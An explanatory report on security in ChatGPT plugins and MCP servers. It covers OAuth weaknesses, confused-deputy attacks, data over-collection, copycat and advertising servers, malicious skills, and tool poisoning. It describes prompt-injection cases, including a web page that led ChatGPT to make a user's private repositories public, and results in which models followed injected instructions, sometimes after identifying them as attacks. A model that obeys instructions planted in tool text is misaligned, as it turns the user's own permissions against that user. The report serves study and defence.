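Salt Security says that OpenAI and the plugin companies fixed all the flaws quickly and that it found no evidence of attacks using them. SecurityWeek gives a looser timeline, in which Salt Labs reported the flaws in summer 2023 and the patches followed over the next months. Salt Security's announcement does not describe the patches in technical detail. When it appeared, users had only six days left to start plugin conversations, but GPT actions already used the same kind of login.

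### What MCP adds to the exchange

A ChatGPT plugin's manifest gave the location of the provider's login page. An MCP host may have only a server's address, which the user has just pasted in. Much of MCP's authorization design deals with hosts and servers that have no prior relationship.

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers. The maintainers added OAuth in March 2025 and have tightened the rules several times since. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July specification, still makes authorization optional. A remote server that uses authorization should follow the OAuth rules. A local server should instead take its credentials from the environment in which the host starts it.

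**Server metadata.** A host without a token simply sends its request, and the to-do server refuses it with a reply like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://todo.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="todos:read"
```

The address leads to a short file that lists the authorization servers the to-do service accepts:

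```json
{
  "resource": "https://todo.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.todo.example.com"],
  "scopes_supported": ["todos:read"]
}
```

A second file, on the authorization server, gives the addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that the host therefore does not have to guess where to log in, and an attacker has less opportunity to send it to the wrong address. This helps when the server is honest, but a dishonest server can publish any metadata.

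The host adds a resource parameter, `resource=https://todo.example.com/mcp`, to its requests for a code and a token. The authorization server can then issue a token meant only for that address, and the MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other. Without this restriction, if the to-do service and a payroll service accepted tokens from the same login company, a dishonest employee of the to-do company could take a user's token and try it on the payroll service. The protection depends on the authorization server honoring the parameter, which hosts must send even to servers that ignore it.

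The host should start with the permissions, or scopes, that the server's first reply asks for. If the user later wants to add milk to a to-do list, the server can answer with status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the missing scope, `todos:write`. The host then sends the user through another authorization request. Requesting fewer scopes at the start limits what a stolen token or a mistaken call can do before the user grants more. But if the first reply does not mention a scope, the host requests every scope listed in the metadata file. If the provider lists `todos:write` there, the host will ask every user for write access immediately.

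**Issuer validation.** A host may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the host to send the attacker a code that an honest server issued. The host must now record which authorization server it expects to answer and compare that with the `iss` value in the response. According to Model Context Protocol, the July 2026 version made this check mandatory whenever the value is present. But authorization servers are only advised to send the value, and if a server neither sends nor advertises it, the host proceeds without the check. Under the same version, hosts may not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another.

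**Client registration.** The authorization server also needs at least the host's name, to show on the consent screen, and the address to which it should return the code. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application with each service by hand, which is impractical if any host may connect to any server. MCP therefore initially relied on dynamic client registration, in which the host sends its details to an open endpoint and receives an ID.

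The main weakness, described in Parecki's *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (2026), is that anyone can register with any name and logo. An attacker's program can therefore produce the same consent screen as a well-known chatbot, and the authorization server has nothing outside the registration to check the name and logo against. The method also fills the server's database, since a user who runs the same app on a Windows machine and a Mac creates two registrations, according to Model Context Protocol.

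The replacement was proposed in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025), and it has a host use a web address as its ID. The authorization server fetches the file at that address, which lists the host's name and permitted redirect addresses. An attacker could still copy ChatGPT's logo but could not publish the file on `chatgpt.com`, where OpenAI keeps its own. The authorization server can accept domains it recognises, block known bad ones and show an extra warning for the rest.

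MCP deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026, though it still works with authorization servers that do not support the new files. Parecki lists problems the files leave unsolved. An attacker can register a domain that looks like the real one, so an authorization server that accepts every domain gains little protection against impersonation. Desktop apps are the hardest case, because the authorization code often returns to an address on the user's machine, where any other program could be listening for it.

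### How many servers have no login

These rules have no effect on a server whose provider never turned authorization on. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tried to count such servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, for signs of MCP such as the text `tools/list`, and found 28,715 distinct combinations of network address and port. They then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two of the researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

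Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication, 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

The figure means that a stranger could have called the tools of several thousand servers without a credential, but not that those servers held anything worth protecting. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers (they do not give its size) and found that most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

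The percentage is also weak evidence about the servers that most people use, because a forgotten test machine counts as much as a service with a million users. The search engines can miss servers on private networks or behind firewalls and content delivery networks, and the survey did not cover local servers. Some services are probably counted more than once, because the researchers did not remove duplicates from the full set of 7,973. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates.

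Shaikh and Montaruli cite the figure as a sign that a malicious server operating beside legitimate ones is a realistic threat. That threat may well be realistic, but the figure does not measure dishonesty among the people who run servers, because a login controls only who can call a server. A malicious provider could require a flawless OAuth login and still put instructions for the model in its tool descriptions.

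*Exposed by Design* (2026), a later audit, reports that 380 of 414 servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. This larger figure is easy to confuse with the previous one, but it includes servers with fixed tokens and API keys. The comparable share in the survey by Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. A fixed token does not guarantee protection, however. In the cases that *Exposed by Design* reported to software maintainers, the tokens were often predictable or empty. In a wider set of 640 servers, the audit also counted 687 tools that required no login and appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run operating-system commands. An open server with such a tool is dangerous even if it holds no data, since a stranger could take over the machine.

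A provider can use OAuth and still set it up incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested the logins of 119 servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. On 114 of them, an anonymous caller could register a client with any redirect address. On 81, the authorization server let the caller leave out PKCE or use a weaker form of it, and 72 did not show the user where the authorization code would go. In one case, an attacker who got a user to click a link and approve access could have taken over the user's account by combining a changed redirect address with a missing PKCE check. The researchers did not access real users' data, and their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

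The "every server" result may not hold for OAuth servers in general, because the 119 tested are not typical. The researchers chose only servers with dynamic registration so that they could automate the tests, and they had to exclude 316 that were protected by strict company access controls. The remaining group probably contains a higher share of weak servers than the whole population. Dynamic registration is also partly meant to accept registrations from anyone, though an authorization server can still restrict the redirect addresses. Faulty OAuth is common outside chatbots too. The researchers cite an earlier test of 100 ordinary OAuth providers in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed.

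### The confused deputy

Some attacks succeed without a stolen password or a forged token. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for that person's purposes. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy tells a slightly altered story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output.

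The compiler also recorded each customer's usage in a billing file that customers could not change. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a customer gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had permissions from both the company and the customer, and the check did not establish which it was using.

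An MCP server can be in the same position. Suppose the to-do company's server also enters due dates in the user's online calendar. It then acts as a client of the calendar company, perhaps with one client ID for all its users. When a user first approves the connection, the calendar company stores a cookie in the browser so that it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker then registers a program with the to-do company's server and sends the user a link that starts a new login. The calendar company recognises the client ID and the cookie and skips the consent screen. The to-do server receives a valid code and passes the result on to the attacker's program.

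Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server of this kind to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before the server contacts the other company. It also forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the host. The to-do server must obtain a separate token for the calendar, so that the calendar company does not mistake permission to use the to-do service for permission to use the calendar.

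### Valid calls that the user did not want

A chatbot can become a confused deputy even if every server follows these rules. Suppose a user has approved `todos:write` and asks the chatbot to tidy a groceries list shared with a flatmate, Sam. Sam has written one item as an instruction to delete the user's private list of work tasks. If the model follows the item as though it came from the user, it writes a call to `delete_todo`, and the host sends the call with the user's token.

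The to-do server then makes the checks that OpenAI asks of providers. It confirms that the right authorization server signed the token and that the token has not expired, is meant for this service and includes the necessary scope. The token passes, so the server deletes the tasks. Sam had no permission to access that list, but the user did, and the request used the user's permission.

Hardy's solution to the compiler problem would not be enough here. He concluded that computers needed capabilities, which are references to a file or other resource that also carry the permission to use it. A customer without access to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it. But the chatbot's user is allowed to delete the work list. The server would need information about whose words led to the call, which an access token does not contain. The host may not have that information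 either, since the model processed the user's message and Sam's item in the same context.

A model can also make an unwanted call by misunderstanding the user. If a user types "I'm done with the groceries" to say that the shopping is finished, the model may delete the list instead of marking the items as bought. The token is as valid for this call as for one the user explicitly requested.

OAuth records the user's consent when the user connects the service. Dissanayaka points out that the model may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never foresaw. Some authorization servers also issue a refresh token, which lets the host get new access tokens without another login. This is convenient for a long task, but the original approval may stay in force for months.

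Narrower scopes can reduce the damage. If the to-do company had a separate `todos:delete` scope, a user who only added items would not have approved it, and the deletion call that followed Sam's item would have failed with `insufficient_scope`. The host would then probably have opened a consent screen, which might have made the user suspicious. Under MCP, however, hosts are supposed to include the scopes they already have when they request a new one, so that earlier permissions are not lost. Someone who approved `todos:delete` once to clear an old list would usually give the chatbot that permission for later conversations too, unless the host also asked for confirmation before each deletion.

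## Plugin providers that mislead users or collect too much

A login doesn't stop a provider from asking for data the plugin doesn't need, copying another company's plugin, or wording a description so that the model chooses the plugin over its competitors. Iqbal and colleagues looked for these problems in ChatGPT's first plugin store between June 6 and July 31, 2023.

### The study of 268 plugins

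The researchers began with attacks known from websites, phones and smart-home devices, and kept those that plugins, users or OpenAI could have carried out. They added new ones by working through how each party could harm the others. They then read the manifests and API specifications of the 268 plugins by hand, noting what each plugin did, whether users had to link an account, and what data it collected. If a plugin seemed capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the relevant function in ChatGPT. They revised the list of attacks as they learned more, and examined a few plugins from later dates. Iqbal and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2024.

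The resulting classification sorts attacks by the parties involved and the attacker's goal. The last column gives the number of plugins that showed the capability:

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate users | 37 |
| | Harvest users' data | 35 |
| | Take over a user's account | 27 |
| | Take over a user's machine | 2 |
| | Refuse service to users | 2 |
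| | Overload a plugin (attack by users) | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the platform or a chat session | 6 |
| | Divert or invent a plugin's answers (attack by the platform) | 1 |
| | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| | Influence requests to another plugin | 2 |

The researchers list four more goals for which they counted no plugin, such as favouring a partner's plugin.

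Misleading answers can also come from the model rather than the plugin. In one test, the researchers enabled two shopping plugins, Uniket and Tira, and asked for shoes. ChatGPT recommended the same products from both, but Tira sells beauty products and the links to its shop did not work, so the model had very likely invented Tira's answer.

The plugins in the table had the means to cause harm, but their providers may not have intended any. The researchers note that bugs, careless privacy practices, unclear interfaces or the limits of the platform could explain what they saw. One method they list for taking over an account is to abuse access that the user has granted, and an honest to-do plugin that also updates the user's online calendar would be able to do that too. Adding up the rows could count the same plugin more than once, because some methods, such as imitating another plugin, are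 listed for both taking over accounts and capturing requests.

The researchers carried out no attacks. They considered submitting a harmful plugin to test OpenAI's review, but decided against it because it might accidentally hurt real users. The study therefore shows what was in the store, but not what a determined attacker could have got past the reviewers.

### Requests for credentials

Two plugins, AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug, helped users manage their servers through SSH, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely. AutoInfra1 asked users to add its public key to the list of keys their server accepted and then share the server's address. ChatSSHPlug asked directly for a password or private key. Either method could give the provider full control of the machine. Even if the provider was honest, an intruder on its systems could have gained the same control.

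Both plugins needed some access to function, so the requests are not evidence of bad intent. The researchers recommend that platforms support such uses without exposing critical credentials, for example through OAuth.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the current rules for its directory, forbid plugins from collecting passwords, API keys or login codes. ChatSSHPlug would clearly break this rule. AutoInfra1 is harder to judge because a server's address is not a secret and the public key belongs to the provider. A reviewer who only searched for password fields would miss it.

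OpenAI already banned collecting credentials when GPTs replaced plugins, but some providers broke the ban. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) examined 4,592 Actions from about 119,000 GPTs collected in May 2024. They used a language model to sort the descriptions of the Actions' inputs by data type, and human reviewers found about 92% of a sample correctly sorted. Of the GPTs with Actions, 9.1% included one that collected security credentials. API keys were the most common, at 6.1%, while passwords appeared in 0.7%.

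One of these GPTs, a task manager called Cax TaskPal, used an outside Action, Cal AI, that collected the user's name and password. The GPT's explanation was that they were needed for OAuth. This is hard to believe, since OAuth makes sharing a password unnecessary.

### Conversations and personal details

PDF Exporter turned ChatGPT conversations into PDF files, and Reflect Notes helped users reflect on them. Both plugins sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, in full or in summary, to the provider's server. When Iqbal and colleagues tried PDF Exporter in a conversation containing login credentials, ChatGPT sent those too. The provider promised in its privacy policy not to collect, store or share personal information, but the researchers found nothing in the API specification that would filter out such information. Reflect Notes advertised end-to-end encryption, but the researchers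 saw that it received the conversation unencrypted.

PDF Exporter's provider may have deleted each conversation after making the file and so believed it had collected nothing, but users had no way to check whether it had deleted them.

Some providers tried to limit the data they received and failed. The provider of a plugin called Magic wrote in its description that the model did not need to ask for a user's name or email address. The researchers gave ChatGPT personal details, including a date of birth and health problems, and then asked it to arrange travel through Magic. ChatGPT followed the instruction literally by not asking for any details, but it included the ones it had been given in its request. The provider of Clinical Trial Radar, a plugin that helped users find medical trials, instructed the model to limit and anonymize the data it collected. The researchers did not see ChatGPT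 try to do either, and it did not warn users against sharing too much.

OpenAI now requires each input to be specific and necessary for the tool's task. A tool must not request the full conversation history, raw transcripts or broad fields included "just in case". A plugin like PDF Exporter would have to work with excerpts that the user or model sends, which may be less useful to someone who wants to save a whole conversation.

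Narrow inputs would not have fully solved Magic's problem, because the model generates the text that goes in them. The to-do company's `add_todo` has only two short text fields, and a reviewer would probably not object to either. If the user has mentioned that Sam, the flatmate, is diabetic, the model could still write "insulin for Sam" as the item. The company would then hold health information about someone who has never used its plugin.

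Wu and colleagues found that about half of the GPT Actions they studied collected five or more items of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. In a GPT called Healthy Chef, the recipe Action received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, but an advertising Action received the entire request, including health information that was not needed to find a recipe. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) found that conversational information was the most frequently collected type of data, with 738 GPTs collecting it.

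Users could not rely on privacy policies to learn what data Actions collected. Only 5.8% of the Actions in the study by Wu and colleagues clearly disclosed all the data they collected, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. The researchers compared the policies with the input descriptions, so their results do not show what data providers kept or how they used it. A long list of inputs can be legitimate, since a travel search may need dates, places and the number of passengers.

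### Duplicate plugins

The 2023 store listed two plugins called Upskillr with the same code, one hosted at `upskillr.ai` and the other at `bestviewsreviews.com`. Only the first site offered services that matched the plugin. The second plugin's server did not respond when Iqbal and colleagues tested it, so they could not tell whether its provider had meant to deceive anyone. They also found a duplicate of a plugin called Scraper.

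A user who installed a copy of the Upskillr plugin by mistake could have sent personal data to a stranger. OpenAI's domain rules did not prevent this, because a copy satisfied them if it was hosted entirely on its own domain.

OpenAI now prohibits impersonation and copycat designs, and accepts submissions only from people or organisations whose identity it has verified. The directory displays the verified name, which helps users who know which company should be behind a plugin. If a reviewer missed the copy, someone who had never heard of Upskillr would have to find out which of two verified companies made the original.

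### Descriptions that attract the model

AMZPRO helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon, and its plugin description included an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the user's language, but when AMZPRO was enabled but not in use, it answered an Urdu request in English and continued in English for the rest of the session. The change was easy to notice and mostly harmless. Iqbal and colleagues include it because a provider could use the same influence to mislead users or obtain their data. Hidden instructions that steal data are a more serious form of the problem.

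In its plugin's description, Expedia told the model to use the plugin "ALWAYS" and for "ANY" travel-related query. The researchers installed it alongside the Trip.com and Klook travel plugins and asked travel questions. ChatGPT sent the questions to Expedia without asking which service the user preferred. Because the researchers did not repeat the test with a neutral description, it does not show whether the wording or something else, such as the model's familiarity with Expedia, caused this.

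*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) later reported a more controlled experiment, which offered models two tools with the same interface and changed only the description of one. According to *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, chose the edited tool more than ten times as often when its description combined assertive wording, claims that the tool was maintained, and examples of its use. Both models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently, but the result makes it more plausible that Expedia's wording had an effect.

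A plugin's description can also attract requests even if it contains no instructions. Lexi Shopper, a plugin that recommended products from Amazon, mentioned Amazon in its description. ChatGPT sent it requests even when the user had asked not to use a third-party service. In another test, the researchers enabled Tira's own plugin and one called Jio, which could also search Tira's shop. When they asked to shop from Tira, ChatGPT used Jio.

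The likely reason is that models choose tools whose descriptions resemble the request. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that similarity in meaning between the request and the description was the strongest predictor of which tool a model chose. Tira's description for users said that the shop sold only beauty products, but its description for the model left this out, perhaps through carelessness. As a result, ChatGPT sent Tira requests for groceries, which it could not fulfil.

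OpenAI now forbids text that manipulates how the model chooses between plugins. Providers may not write descriptions that disparage competitors or recommend using the plugin more broadly than its purpose warrants, and they may not give tools names such as `pick_me` or `best`. Expedia's 2023 description would break these rules. It is less clear what a reviewer should do about Lexi Shopper, since an accurate description of a plugin that searches Amazon can hardly avoid the word "Amazon".

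### OpenAI's response to the researchers

Iqbal and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI before publishing them. OpenAI thanked them for helping to keep the platform secure, but had determined that the issues did not pose a security risk to it. The researchers replied that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk, and that OpenAI should take them seriously. OpenAI directed them to a separate form for reporting problems with the model itself, such as invented answers and ignored instructions, and they used it.

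Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as the platform. If a provider misused its customers' SSH access, OpenAI's systems would remain secure while the customers lost control of their servers. This distinction would not explain the dismissal of AMZPRO, whose description changed how ChatGPT itself behaved.

The researchers also informed the plugin companies. At least one had reported its problem to OpenAI as well, because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI didn't. OpenAI's current guidelines address most of these cases, although the company may have adopted them for other reasons.

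### Review in 2023

OpenAI's early review missed violations that were easy to spot. The company prohibited the words "ChatGPT" and "plugin" in descriptions, but the edX plugin's description contained both. OpenAI also did not allow providers to charge for plugins, but PlaylistAI asked users to pay and mentioned the payment in its description.

In the forum thread *What triggers an app re-verify?*, an OpenAI employee wrote that it was "just me doing plugin reviews, along with 100 other things". The employee also said that OpenAI enforced its rule on changed plugins with a program that compared each plugin's manifest with a stored copy and removed the plugin from the store if they differed. New users could not install it until it passed another review, but existing users could keep using it.

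This gave existing users little protection from a provider that turned dishonest. They could see that the plugin was now "unverified", but the label was hard to interpret. In *Plugin review status is causing lots of confusion*, a developer reported that some users thought the red shield beside it was a malware warning. OpenAI replied that it was good for people to uninstall unverified plugins, since the company could no longer vouch for those plugins.

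The rule also burdened honest providers. One developer's plugin disappeared from the store for four days after its manifest changed. Another developer reported that OpenAI stopped renewing the login tokens of unverified plugins that used OAuth, so existing users lost access to those plugins. The OpenAI employee advised developers to change the manifest as little as possible.

OpenAI did not yet check the OpenAPI file in this way. Developers in *Do changes to openapi.yaml and API routes require resubmission* concluded that editing the file required no new review, and OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Process for updating plugins*, confirmed that such edits reached users immediately. A provider might therefore add a manipulative endpoint description without losing any new customers, even though correcting a spelling mistake in the manifest could keep new customers away for days.

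### Review today

Publishing a plugin now takes more preparation. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a provider with an MCP server has to verify its identity and prove control of the server's domain. OpenAI then scans the server's tools automatically. The provider also supplies a test account, a video, five examples of requests the plugin should handle, and three examples of requests it should not, such as a request to show notes from someone else's workspace.

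After a plugin is published, OpenAI scans its server every day. If the to-do company rewords the description of `add_todo`, the new text goes live once it passes the automatic checks. If the checks find a problem, ChatGPT keeps using the approved description until the company corrects the text or wins an appeal. A new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it. Changes to skills or to the plugin's own description require a new upload.

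In 2023, a developer suggested keeping the approved version of a plugin in use while OpenAI reviewed the next one. OpenAI replied that this was not really possible, because calls based on the old specification would fail if the provider had changed its server. The company now requires providers to keep their servers compatible with the approved version. This protects existing users better, and an honest provider no longer loses its listing over a small edit.

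The daily scan covers a tool's definition but not the code on the provider's server, so it would not show whether the to-do company had started copying items to an advertiser. A test account might not reveal this either, because the provider creates the account, and a dishonest one could program its server to stop the copying whenever a reviewer logged in.

Reviewers who read an app's code before publication also cannot always predict what text the model will receive. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) analysed the code of 806 apps in ChatGPT's directory and found that some assembled messages to the model while running, often from content that the provider's server had just sent.

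The number of submissions makes detailed testing harder. Wang and colleagues counted 122 apps in December 2025 and 888 by early May 2026, with 369 arriving in March. OpenAI says it may use automated scans or manual reviews, so a person may not examine every change.

### Changes outside OpenAI's directory

Many MCP servers never go through this process, because users can connect their host directly to a server's address. *MCP-38* (2026) describes a "rug pull", in which a server earns trust with harmless tools and later replaces their descriptions or code. It reports that MCP hosts did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. OpenAI holds back suspicious changes, which would prevent some rug pulls, but only for plugins in its directory.

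Most changes are presumably ordinary maintenance. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers, about 18 per server. A host that warned users about every new version would produce so many warnings that users might soon stop reading them.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of its entries had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a different description. Each of these descriptions covers a whole server and is limited to 100 characters. Bharti did not observe the tool descriptions that a model reads, which may change more or less often.

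Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as it changes, together with regular checks of the whole registry. OpenAI's daily scans come close to this for the tools in its own directory. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often before would save effort, but Bharti found that it would catch only about a tenth of the servers whose descriptions later changed. About half of the changes occurred in entries that were new to the registry and had no history to rank.

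Servers can also disappear before anyone checks them again. *Exposed by Design* found that 193 of 464 servers were unreachable about three days after its audit had confirmed them.

### Advertising in tool results

A provider can mislead users about why it recommends a product. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for paid content on 101,363 MCP servers that anyone could connect to in November 2026. They found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%), and 226 returned ads in response to test queries. Most of the operators' own ads were affiliate links, which earn the provider a commission if the user buys something.

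Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit label such as "sponsored", and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Even a labelled ad may not look like one to the user, because the label goes to the model, which can leave it out of its answer. The ads often depended on the request, and the servers returned substantially different ones when the researchers added an intention to buy to the same topic.

An affiliate link does not prove that the recommendation is bad, because the provider may have chosen the product on its merits and added the link afterwards. The count is also a lower bound, because it excludes the 159,724 servers that required credentials and the test queries could reveal only some of the ads on the others. OpenAI bans advertising in its directory. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers mark each ad in a separate field, which a host could show to the user regardless of what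 the model wrote.

### Malicious skills

The clearest evidence of deliberate deception comes from skills. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that indexed public code without vetting it. A search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287, which the researchers ran in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys. They then examined by hand the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. One was a calculator with a hidden program that gave an attacker control of the user's machine.

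One actor produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, using templates to impersonate known brands. The share of skills that were malicious could be higher than 0.16%, because the first search may have missed some and each test run lasted at most 60 seconds.

Other surveys give very different figures. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills on the skill marketplace ClawHub, roughly 20% of its entries. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and identified 82 that concealed harmful functions behind legitimate ones. The surveys covered different marketplaces and used different standards of proof, and one large campaign can change a marketplace's figure within days. The percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for skills in general, or for OpenAI's directory, where the company scans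 every skill.

Automatic scanners seem to raise many false warnings. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. False warnings are a more likely explanation than a very large number of malicious skills, since fewer than 4% of the skills flagged in Liu and colleagues' first search turned out to be malicious.

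The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them, but the skills may return. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub and found attackers republishing the same skill under new names or as new authors. OpenAI's identity check should make this harder, because a banned provider would need another verified person or company to publish the copy.

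## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions and results

AMZPRO's provider changed the language of ChatGPT's replies with one line in a plugin description. A hostile provider could instead write a line that gets the model to open a private list and copy it into a call to another tool. Prompt injection of this kind is possible for three reasons:

1. Tool descriptions, tool results and the user's request all reach the model as one text.
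2. Nothing in that text enforces whose instructions count.
3. The model can act with the user's authority.

Anyone who writes text that the model reads may therefore be able to steer what it does.

The text a model reads has labels, such as the call identifier on each tool result, and companies train their models to treat results differently from a user's request. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls the company's research on this the Instruction Hierarchy. But training only makes the model more likely to ignore an instruction in the wrong place, such as a tool result. An ordinary program can offer a firmer guarantee. If someone adds a to-do item called "delete everything", the to-do company's server stores the two words and never treats them as a command. The model might treat them as one, because it interprets the item along with the rest of its context.

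The harm hidden instructions can do depends on which tools the user has connected. A chatbot that can only look up the weather might give a false forecast, while one with access to email and to-do lists could become a confused deputy, sending messages and deleting items with the user's permissions.

### Dishonest providers and honest tools

Tool poisoning is prompt injection that a provider places in a tool's own description, input fields or results. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the model uses descriptions to plan, the notes on input fields to write arguments, and results to decide what to do next. A poisoned description can therefore affect a conversation even if the model never calls the tool. They cite an automated attack method that works this way and succeeded 84.2% of the time in its developers' tests.

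A legitimate tool can also deliver an attack, as the to-do service did when it returned the item that Sam, the flatmate, had written as an instruction. Email and web search tools return text from strangers, who can attack without persuading anyone to install a plugin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that attackers may not even need to choose a victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every chatbot that summarises them.

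Checking a provider's identity or comparing a tool's description with an earlier version can help protect against a dishonest provider. Neither measure would detect an instruction in Sam's item, because the provider and the description are both genuine. Conversely, a user who never lets the chatbot open a web page can still receive a poisoned description.

An injection can succeed without any further tool call. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help finding an apartment, and hidden text in a listing gets the model to recommend that apartment regardless of the user's preferences. The user might then sign a lease because of that answer, even though the chatbot only read web pages.

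### Rehberger's plugin demonstration

In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a stranger's web page could make ChatGPT misuse a plugin. *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack on a user who had enabled the plugins WebPilot, which read web pages, and Chat With Code, which worked with the user's GitHub account. ChatGPT read Rehberger's page through WebPilot, followed the instructions on the page, and used Chat With Code to make all the user's private repositories public. The same method could also create repositories and steal private code.

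WebPilot fetched a page, as its users wanted. Salt Labs had reached GitHub accounts through a flaw in a plugin's login, but Rehberger's attack worked with a valid login and would have worked even if OAuth had been implemented perfectly.

Rehberger also looked at how many other plugins might be exposed. Of the 445 approved plugins he found, 51 used OAuth, which he took as a sign that they could act for users or reach personal data. He tested a few and found more vulnerable ones, but did not give a rate. By then, OpenAI had announced that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Rehberger saw little sign that reviewers enforced the rule. He contacted the company at least four times with little response, and some plugin developers never answered him. He wanted OpenAI to fix the problem in ChatGPT itself so that protection would not depend on every plugin provider.

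### A measurement across 12 configurations

Rehberger's demonstration proved that such attacks could work, but not how often. Shaikh and Montaruli measured tool poisoning on a much larger scale in July 2026. In each test, they connected a model to a malicious MCP server and an honest one that had tools for handling files and sending web requests. They put a secret in a folder the model could read and gave the model an ordinary request. A separate web server acted as the attacker's machine and recorded any requests it received.

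The researchers wrote 45 attack scenarios, 26 of which targeted a tool's description. They ran each scenario with 18 models in 12 configurations (eleven agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain API), for a total of 9,720 combinations. Of these, 9,215 produced a verdict. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of those, or 22.9%.

"Succeeded" covers three levels of evidence:

- In 1,371 cases (64.9% of the successes), the host carried out a tool call that served the attack, but the attacker's machine received nothing.
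- In 487 cases (23.0%), the attacker's machine received a request without the secret.
- In 255 cases (12.1%), it received the secret.

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 2.8% of the tests with a verdict. That figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the first-level cases the model called a tool on the malicious server. The test server only recorded these calls and sent back a made-up reply, but a real attacker would have received the arguments, though they did not necessarily contain the secret. In another 290 cases, the model only read a planted file. The 22.9% is best understood as the share of tests in which the model took at least one step the attacker wanted.

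The average also conceals very large differences between models. These are ten of the 18:

| Model | Successful attacks | Tests with a verdict | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
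| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. A model can also recognise an attack and still follow it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

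The ranking may partly reflect differences in training data. The scenarios came from published techniques and were the same for every model, so a company that trained on similar examples would have had an advantage. Each test also consisted of a single user request, so an attacker could not build up to the harmful step over a longer conversation.

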